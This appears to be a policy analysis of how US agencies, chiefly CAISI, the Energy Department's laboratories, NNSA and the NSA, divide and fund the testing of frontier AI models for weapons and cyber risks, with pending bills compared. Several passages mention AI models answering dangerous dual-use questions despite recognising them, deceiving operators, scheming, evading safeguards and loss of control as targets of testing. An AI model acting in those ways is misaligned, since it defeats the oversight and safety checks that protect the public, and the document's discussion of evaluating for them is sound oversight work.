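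The agreement lasts five years, so it should run until August 2029. Because it rests on the two departments' statutory powers, President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 and replacement of Memorandum 25 did not cancel it. Neither department has announced a withdrawal. But the agreement creates no legal obligations, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. All three signatories had left government by early 2025, so its value depends on how much their successors care about it.

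In a newer memorandum from August 2026, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science agreed to work together on the Genesis Mission, in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials design. The announcement does not mention testing AI models for danger.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI and the laboratories can work together through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group on testing AI for national security that CAISI chairs. Its members develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and jointly assess risks and run red-team exercises. According to NIST, each agency contributes specialists, technical infrastructure and other resources. The taskforce covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

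Ten Energy Department laboratories are founding members of the Taskforce, so the department could contribute weapons scientists, chemists and power-grid specialists as well as computers. The arrangement would be most useful for nuclear testing. For example, if Google DeepMind gave CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, CAISI's staff could test its knowledge of biology and its hacking skill. A Livermore physicist invited through the Taskforce could then question it about nuclear weapons on a classified system and report whether the answers would help anyone build one. Google would need an agreement only with CAISI, not with the laboratory.

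This could fix the main weakness of NNSA's known testing, which covers only one company's models. The published terms of the May 2026 agreements do not rule this out, since they allow both outside evaluators and classified testing. But no agency or company has announced such a test, and NIST has not said which ten laboratories belong to the Taskforce or how many people they send. The Taskforce is not known to have published an assessment of any model.

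Taskforce membership commits an agency to little. The Energy Department can decide how many people to send to the Taskforce's meetings and tests, and since June 2026 it has not had to share its test results with CAISI.

### Who pays for a laboratory's help

CAISI is not publicly known to have paid any national laboratory. Under the 2024 memorandum, each department covers its own costs, so CAISI can use the laboratories' experts for free, but only as long as an Energy Department office is willing to pay them.

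CAISI could instead commission the work, but it would then have to reimburse the laboratory's full costs. As a rough guide, Argonne's federal research spending in fiscal year 2024 was about $284,000 per employee, including equipment and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's entire allocation would support about 35 laboratory staff for a year.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting both its annual allocation and that year's share of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer found that the UK's AI Security Institute still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press, which counted only the annual allocation, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million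 to $90 million.

Funding matters more than the formal division of roles. CAISI has agreements with the developers but can't afford many laboratory specialists, and the Energy Department, which employs those specialists, has no programme dedicated to lending them out.

### DualChem, a test CAISI built with a company

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. Scale builds tests for government and industry, and its partnership with CAISI began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which security subject to start with.

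DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including how to design and make molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can easily learn to refuse, while DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of making a protein, where the same process can produce a useful material or a harmful one.

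Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. With 600 questions, chance alone could move that top score by about four percentage points in either direction. The gap between the best models and the typical one is too large to be explained by chance alone, but two models three points apart can't be ranked with confidence.

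The accuracy figures do not show how dangerous the models are. If a model's chance of getting each step of a five-step procedure right equaled its score, a model at 50 percent would get all five right about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), and one at 67 percent about 13.5 percent (0.67⁵), more than four times as often. Real steps are not independent, and a skilled chemist would catch some errors that a beginner might miss. Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift for novices, among other things, but measuring it would take a comparison group without AI, and FedScoop reported none.

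The more useful finding about safeguards is that models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. The models also differed widely from human experts in judging how serious a question was. So a developer can't assume that a model will be cautious with a question it recognises as dangerous.

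DualChem took about 20 months from the announcement of the partnership to publication, slightly longer than the 17 months Los Alamos and OpenAI needed for their ten-person biology study. But testers can run DualChem on a new model much faster than they could repeat the Los Alamos experiment.

### Why CAISI went to a company

Funding partly explains why CAISI worked with Scale rather than a national laboratory. CAISI and Scale used a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, the same kind of contract that national laboratories sign with companies. Federal law lets an agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but not pay the private partner. Scale had a commercial reason to cover its own costs. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "go build this over and over again" for other subjects. A national laboratory can't work for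 free in the hope of later sales.

CAISI also didn't need a laboratory for this job. DualChem covers ordinary chemistry that university-trained specialists know, so its questions and answers require no classified knowledge. A laboratory would have added more to a test about chemical weapons themselves. Livermore, for example, is one of the few American laboratories that the international chemical weapons watchdog has approved to analyse samples for traces of such weapons.

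Fenkell stressed that the questions must stay secret, because a model that has already seen a test will score too well on it. That secrecy now depends partly on Scale, which has commercial ties to AI developers. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Several national laboratories also work with AI companies, so they are not obviously more independent, but no developer has a comparable ownership stake in one.

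DualChem also became public while CAISI was under instructions not to publish its assessments of models. A benchmark with overall results is less sensitive than an assessment of one company's product, but a private partner was still able to report on the state of AI safeguards when the government's own testers said little publicly.

### White House control over CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). That office oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, so Fall was well placed to connect them with CAISI. He resigned in July after about three months. Commerce made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and CAISI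 still had no permanent director in November.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The order gave the NSA and others the job of measuring AI's hacking ability. This account comes from unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some administration officials objected that the order had set up a new group to do CAISI's existing work. The White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but testing continued inside the government.

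The halt wasn't complete, because in July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make the model's parameters public by 27 July. On 41 tasks that required breaking into software, neither Kimi K3 nor another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, achieved a full exploit, meaning complete success in making the target run the attacker's own code. The leading American models did so on 20 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. No official has explained why this report was acceptable when others were not. The reason may be the British partner's involvement or the model's Chinese origin.

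Members of both parties wanted CAISI to publish more. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible and work alongside the NSA. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had left propaganda and censorship out of its latest reports on Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

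In a third letter, dated 3 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies were responsible for judging the risks of AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They listed Commerce, CAISI, NIST, the NSA, CISA, two White House bodies and "other relevant agencies", but did not name the Energy Department. The Energy Secretary was not among the six officials they wrote to. Two months after Trump dropped the Department's nuclear assignment from the public record, even senators who follow AI testing closely did not treat the Department as an obvious part of that testing.

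CAISI had limited influence in its own department, too. In June, the Commerce Department used an export control to bar foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted it fully after 18 days. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. Senior officials in the White House and the Treasury had more influence.

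In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

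Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters of the move say that CAISI could gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics have the stronger evidence, because officials had already halted publication, overruling the testers, before any staff moved. However, the move may help CAISI work with the laboratories. Kratsios also provides general leadership for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's largest AI programme, so he would have a say over both.

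### Comparing the two testers by domain

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Domain | Who has the knowledge | Who has access to models | Who pays | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA and the weapons laboratories | NNSA, directly from Anthropic; CAISI for five developers | NNSA | Very little is publishable; Anthropic reports general conclusions |
| Biological | Both, with hands-on research at Los Alamos | CAISI for five developers; Los Alamos, directly from OpenAI | CAISI for its own tests; Los Alamos for its study | Los Alamos has published; CAISI is restricted |
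| Chemical | Both, plus Scale AI; the laboratories for classified work | CAISI for five developers | CAISI and Scale, each for its own part; no Energy Department spending announced | Scale has published; CAISI is restricted |
| Cyber | NSA, CISA and CAISI; the laboratories for the power grid | Developers offer models voluntarily to the government; CAISI also has its agreements | NSA and its partner agencies; CAISI; the Energy Department for grid testbeds | NSA's benchmarks are classified; CAISI is restricted |

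In each domain, the relationship between the Energy Department's testing and CAISI's depends on who holds the agreement with the developer, who pays, and who writes the conclusions.

NNSA and CAISI are unlikely to duplicate each other's nuclear tests. NNSA has its own agreement with Anthropic, pays its own specialists and judges the models' answers. CAISI could not replace any of this, because it lacks the secret information needed to judge the answers. It also doesn't list nuclear weapons among its subjects. But NNSA needs CAISI to test models from companies with which it has no agreement of its own. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the most obvious route to those models. If CAISI lost its standing with developers, NNSA would have to negotiate with each company separately, and no law would oblige any of them to agree.

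CAISI depends on NNSA's testing, but CAISI staff without the right clearance cannot check NNSA's conclusions. CAISI therefore might not notice if NNSA tested badly or stopped testing.

The Energy Department and CAISI duplicate some of each other's biological testing, and some of that duplication is useful. Both have had access to OpenAI's models, and each pays for its own work and reaches its own conclusions. Los Alamos published its findings under its scientists' names, while CAISI's go mainly to developers and other agencies. Their methods have differed so far, since Los Alamos watched beginners do real laboratory work.

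Testing by a second team is useful when a mistake could be serious. If two teams each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability and work independently, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent. The benefit shrinks if they use the same questions or consult the same experts, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. It would be wasteful for both agencies to spend months writing nearly identical biology questions, work that the TRAINS Taskforce could divide between them.

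Neither the Energy Department nor the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, leads classified biological testing, and the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests lost its presidential mandate in June 2026. There may be no one doing this work now, unless it continues out of public view or the new memorandum's classified annex revives it.

In chemical testing, the competition is mostly between the national laboratories and companies. CAISI holds the agreements with developers and has already found a partner willing to pay for building a test. A laboratory will usually lose to such a partner unless the Energy Department pays for the laboratory's time. According to Fenkell, the government would still analyse the results and make the policy decisions, so the competition is over who supplies the expertise. The laboratories have a clear advantage only where a test requires secret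 knowledge or handling real chemical agents. It is unknown whether CAISI wants such tests.

In cyber testing, the competition is mainly between CAISI and the NSA. CAISI still has its agreements with developers and, according to Reuters, a role in the framework for testing models before release, but the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The instruction to stop publishing removed much of what set CAISI's cyber tests apart, because outside researchers and customers could use its findings but can't use the NSA's classified ones.

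The Energy Department's testing barely overlaps with CAISI's. Its laboratories mainly test whether AI can defend or damage a power grid, while CAISI has tested how well a model hacks. Duplication is more likely between Livermore's Stormbreaker testbed and the Genesis project in which another part of NIST will evaluate AI agents that protect power grids.

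## Bills and arguments over which agency should test AI models

No statute assigns the testing of AI models to an agency, so a president can change the division of work between the Energy Department, CAISI and the NSA by signing a new directive. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would set that division in law, but none had passed by early December 2026. Two would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory. Others would keep testing under the Commerce Department or give it to the NSA. A policy group wants outside assessors to check the NSA's process.

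### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers would have to take part and, if the Secretary asked, hand over a model's code, training data, design details and parameters. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

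The bill treats anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use as a developer. A small firm that retrained a very large open-weight model to read contracts could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the Secretary requests. If the testers found that a model could help someone build a weapon, they would report this to the developer, which could still lawfully release it. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a company could argue that it had taken part once it handed the model over, while the Department could argue that the company must also wait for the result. With $1 million a day at stake, that dispute would probably end up in court.

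The testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, scheming (an AI system deceiving the people who run it), use as a weapon by an adversary, and threats to infrastructure. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, subjects on which weapons scientists have no special knowledge. The bill never mentions nuclear weapons, NNSA or the national laboratories.

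Within 360 days the Secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *Review* (2025), called this a de facto regulatory scheme and noted that the bill provides no new funding. The first criticism is partly right, since a fine and a ban on release are regulation even if the testers cannot reject a model. The lack of funding is the more practical problem, because companies would have to supply their models at once while the Department would have to find testers within its existing budget.

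The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI. The committee would have to approve a programme that gives CAISI's work to another department. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote a year later, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In their letter, they cited recent attacks by rogue AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

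The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is a narrower bill that fits the Department's expertise better. It would direct NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after President Trump rescinded NNSA's nuclear assignment.

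KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes the bill's main terms. The national laboratories would test whether a model can generate sensitive nuclear information, get around its safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the testers secure access and technical information. Congress would receive a report within a year and annual updates for seven years. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government already evaluate such risks, and that the bill would formalize a team.

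The ATOMIC Act would let the Department require a company to supply a model for nuclear testing, which it cannot do now. The $2 billion threshold would exempt small firms that adapt someone else's model, but it would also miss a small company with a specialised physics model. Jacobs justified the bill partly by citing the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania. That comparison suits AI that helps run a power plant better than a chatbot that explains weapon design.

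### Writing CAISI into law

CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department, so a future Secretary could close it without asking Congress. The 16 June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the Secretary to set it up in NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI. The centre would run classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers and would have no power to regulate.

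The draft bill lists nuclear threats among CAISI's subjects. CAISI's director would have to consult the Energy Secretary and the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, but would not need anyone's agreement. The bill's clause against duplication covers only other AI work at NIST. CAISI would still need NNSA's specialists to judge a model's answers about weapon design, because the bill does not change the Atomic Energy Act. The bill leaves open whether NNSA would lead the tests for nuclear threats, as it did under President Biden's Memorandum 25.

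The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the proposed $20 million a year was too little. He offered one amendment for $100 million and another to lift the draft's cap of 15 technical experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

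Other members of Congress have included CAISI in broader bills. In February 2026 four senators reintroduced a CAISI bill that would also create standards and testbeds for the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year. It would also have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

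By July this draft had led to the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) says the Commerce Department would license and oversee them, and that penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets its minimum penalty at that amount. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

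Senate leaders have discussed going further. In September, negotiators considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters did not report who would employ the auditors. The laboratories could supply some, but CAISI is the more obvious choice because it is the Secretary's own testing centre.

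### The NSA and outside assessors

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models for testing before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would cover cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

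Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is true of many private auditors, but the government already pays some outside organisations that have both. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants to use these organisations to check the NSA.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process could catch an error. The NSA has less control than the Federation suggests. The order gives Homeland Security and the Treasury a share in developing the benchmarks, though the NSA's director makes the final decision.

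Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint as third-party assessors research centers it already sponsors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where independent assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorize them.

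These centers belong to the same legal category as 16 of the Energy Department's laboratories, but none of the examples is an Energy Department laboratory. The Federation argues that the Pentagon's centers do not rely on AI developers for money, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The centers would probably be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from their sponsor.

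| Proposal | Who would test | Compulsory? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | Yes | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| ATOMIC Act | NNSA and the laboratories, for nuclear risks | Yes | Introduced in July |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | No | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors with a Commerce Department licence | Yes | Trahan is rewriting it |
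| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | Introduced in November |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | NSA and partner agencies, with outside assessors | No | Not a bill |

All the bills in the table will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

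Committee jurisdictions may also affect the choice of agency. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their committees' jurisdictions. That probably favours CAISI, because the committees that oversee the Commerce Department have already done most of the work on AI testing bills.

### Secret knowledge and repeatable results

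The best argument for the Energy Department is that it has the nuclear secrets, the cleared staff and the buildings where staff can work with those secrets. But scientists normally trust a result more once someone else has repeated it, and outsiders can't repeat a classified test because they can't see the questions or the marking. By contrast, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how federal researchers test cars by crashing them with dummies inside, analysing the data and sharing it with the public.

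People with security clearances can repeat a secret test. The government has long kept two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, partly so that each can check the other's work. The National Nuclear Security Administration could ask both to separately grade the same set of a model's answers and publish how closely their grades agreed.

The percentage of matching marks would be misleading. Suppose each laboratory judged 5 percent of the answers dangerous. If they had chosen those answers at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent of the answers, mostly because both would call most of them harmless. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

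κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the markers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree. If the laboratories agreed on 98 percent of the answers, kappa would be (0.98 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.79. NNSA could publish that number without revealing any questions or answers. A kappa that high would show that the result did not depend on one team, but the marks could still be wrong, since specialists with similar training can make the same mistakes.

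Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations, though only "to the extent feasible". Blind presumably means that the testers would not know whose model they were testing. The bill also calls for classified testing without limiting it to weapons. Secrecy is much harder to justify for other subjects, because a test of whether a model deceives its operators need not contain any nuclear secrets. University researchers could repeat such a test if the Department published its method. The Department's secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to give it a nuclear mandate like the ATOMIC Act's, but not every kind of test.

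### Testing companies that are also partners

The Department buys from AI companies, does research with them and promotes their products to its own scientists. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, it would also evaluate their models and could ask the courts to fine the companies. A laboratory that relied on a company's model would then have a reason to test that model leniently.

The laboratories' defenders can reply that scientists learn a model's faults by working with it. Los Alamos, for example, reported mistakes by OpenAI's models after running its biology study with the company. But that was a ten-person experiment with little money at stake. Having to report a finding that could delay a major product or embarrass a Genesis Mission partner would be a harder test of the laboratories' independence.

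The other candidates have conflicts of interest too. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require CAISI both to measure the risks of AI and to ensure continued American leadership in developing it. CAISI's parent department exists largely to help American business. The NSA wants to use powerful models in its own work, so it has a reason to care about their capabilities but perhaps less reason to object to them. The Energy Department's conflict is more direct, because it runs joint projects and shares computers with the companies it would test.

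Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the national laboratories after the Second World War, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety to benefit the industry. In 1973 Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, lost his job after disagreements with the Commission, including over reactor safety. Congress abolished the Commission the next year, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

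The comparison has limits. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, so its conflict of interest could put an unsafe plant into operation. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department could soften a report but would not approve models, at least until Congress acted on its recommendations. The Commission also did much to create the nuclear industry, whereas CSIS points out that private companies have driven frontier AI. The Department therefore has less of its reputation at stake.

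The new regulator makes the safety decisions but still pays national laboratories for research, under rules meant to prevent conflicts of interest. A similar arrangement for AI would let laboratory scientists test models while another agency chose the tests and acted on the results.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. A new agency could start without research partners or products to promote, but it would also lack testers, security clearances and working relationships with developers. It would probably depend on CAISI and the laboratories for several years.

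### CAISI's size and independence

CAISI's main advantage is that developers already give it their models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The request shows a good working relationship, but companies may also prefer a tester that cannot compel them to do anything. Under the House bill, no government could use the information a developer gives CAISI to regulate that developer's related activities.

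More money would solve some of CAISI's problems. If each employee cost roughly as much as one at a laboratory, Obernolte's $100 million a year would pay for about 350 people instead of 35. However, unless Congress lifts the cap, CAISI could hire only 15 experts outside the normal federal hiring and pay rules, many of which do not apply to laboratory contractors.

Funding would not have prevented the White House from stopping CAISI's publications in June 2026. The House bill lets the director publish evaluations when he considers it appropriate, but a director who works for the Commerce Secretary could still be pressured not to publish. The bill also requires a developer's consent before that developer's information is released. Requiring the centre to publish its evaluations, with exceptions for secrets, would protect it better.

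The Energy Department might be no more independent. Its Secretary also works for the President, and NNSA has never published its results on Claude. But both Energy Department bills require regular reports to Congress, so the White House would have to break the law to suppress them. Agencies often deliver such reports late, though, and the most important parts might be classified.

### AI companies near the weapons laboratories

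CSIS sees both security risks and benefits in bringing AI companies closer to the weapons laboratories. Each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and they are likely to choose the weakest one. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to connect to a service. CSIS gives no example of an intruder reaching a laboratory through an AI partner, so this route is plausible but not a known pattern.

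One benefit is that a foreign government might hesitate to steal from an AI company that works beside the nuclear weapons programme, because the United States might respond as if the thief had targeted the weapons. This protection is weak because it works only if the United States can identify the thief, which CSIS itself notes is difficult. Such a response could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

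The more convincing benefit is that the government can train and test models on computers built for national security work. AI might then help find faults in ageing warheads or detect network intruders.

Testing and scientific partnership create different risks. In a test on an isolated network, the laboratory receives a copy of the model and has to release little except the results, though someone must check the model files for malicious code. A scientific partnership sends the laboratory's data to companies and universities through shared clouds. CSIS's warning applies mainly to this sharing, and CSIS recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The Department could accept this advice and still test models for nuclear risks.

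Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary collect the code, parameters and training data of every leading American model. This would create a different danger, because a thief could steal from the whole industry in one break-in. If the models stayed with their developers, the testers would have to send secret questions to company computers. NNSA avoided both problems with Claude by using a government-approved commercial cloud, which may be the best compromise for models whose developers use one.

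### Several testers or one

A second tester may catch what the first one missed, but each extra tester adds less. If each tester independently had a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, a second would cut the chance that all of them miss it from 20 percent to 4 percent, and a third would cut it to 0.8 percent. The risk of theft, however, rises by about the same amount with each tester that holds its own copy of the model. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one of three copies is stolen is about 3 percent.

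Developers would also have to prepare for each test. If every bill passed, a large company with a new model might have to satisfy the Energy Department's general programme, NNSA's nuclear programme, an NSA review and a private auditor, while keeping its voluntary agreement with CAISI. The NSA already wants access to "all" AI models, according to a senior official quoted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

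The 2024 memorandum between the Energy and Commerce departments offered a simple solution by having Commerce negotiate access for both. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no similar provision. Congress could require one agency to receive a model and arrange for the other agencies' specialists to test it there, with a single deadline for everyone. The deadline would limit what the testers could learn. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill gives the NSA at most 60 days, which is enough for automated tests and expert red teaming but far too short for an experiment with volunteers like the one at Los Alamos.
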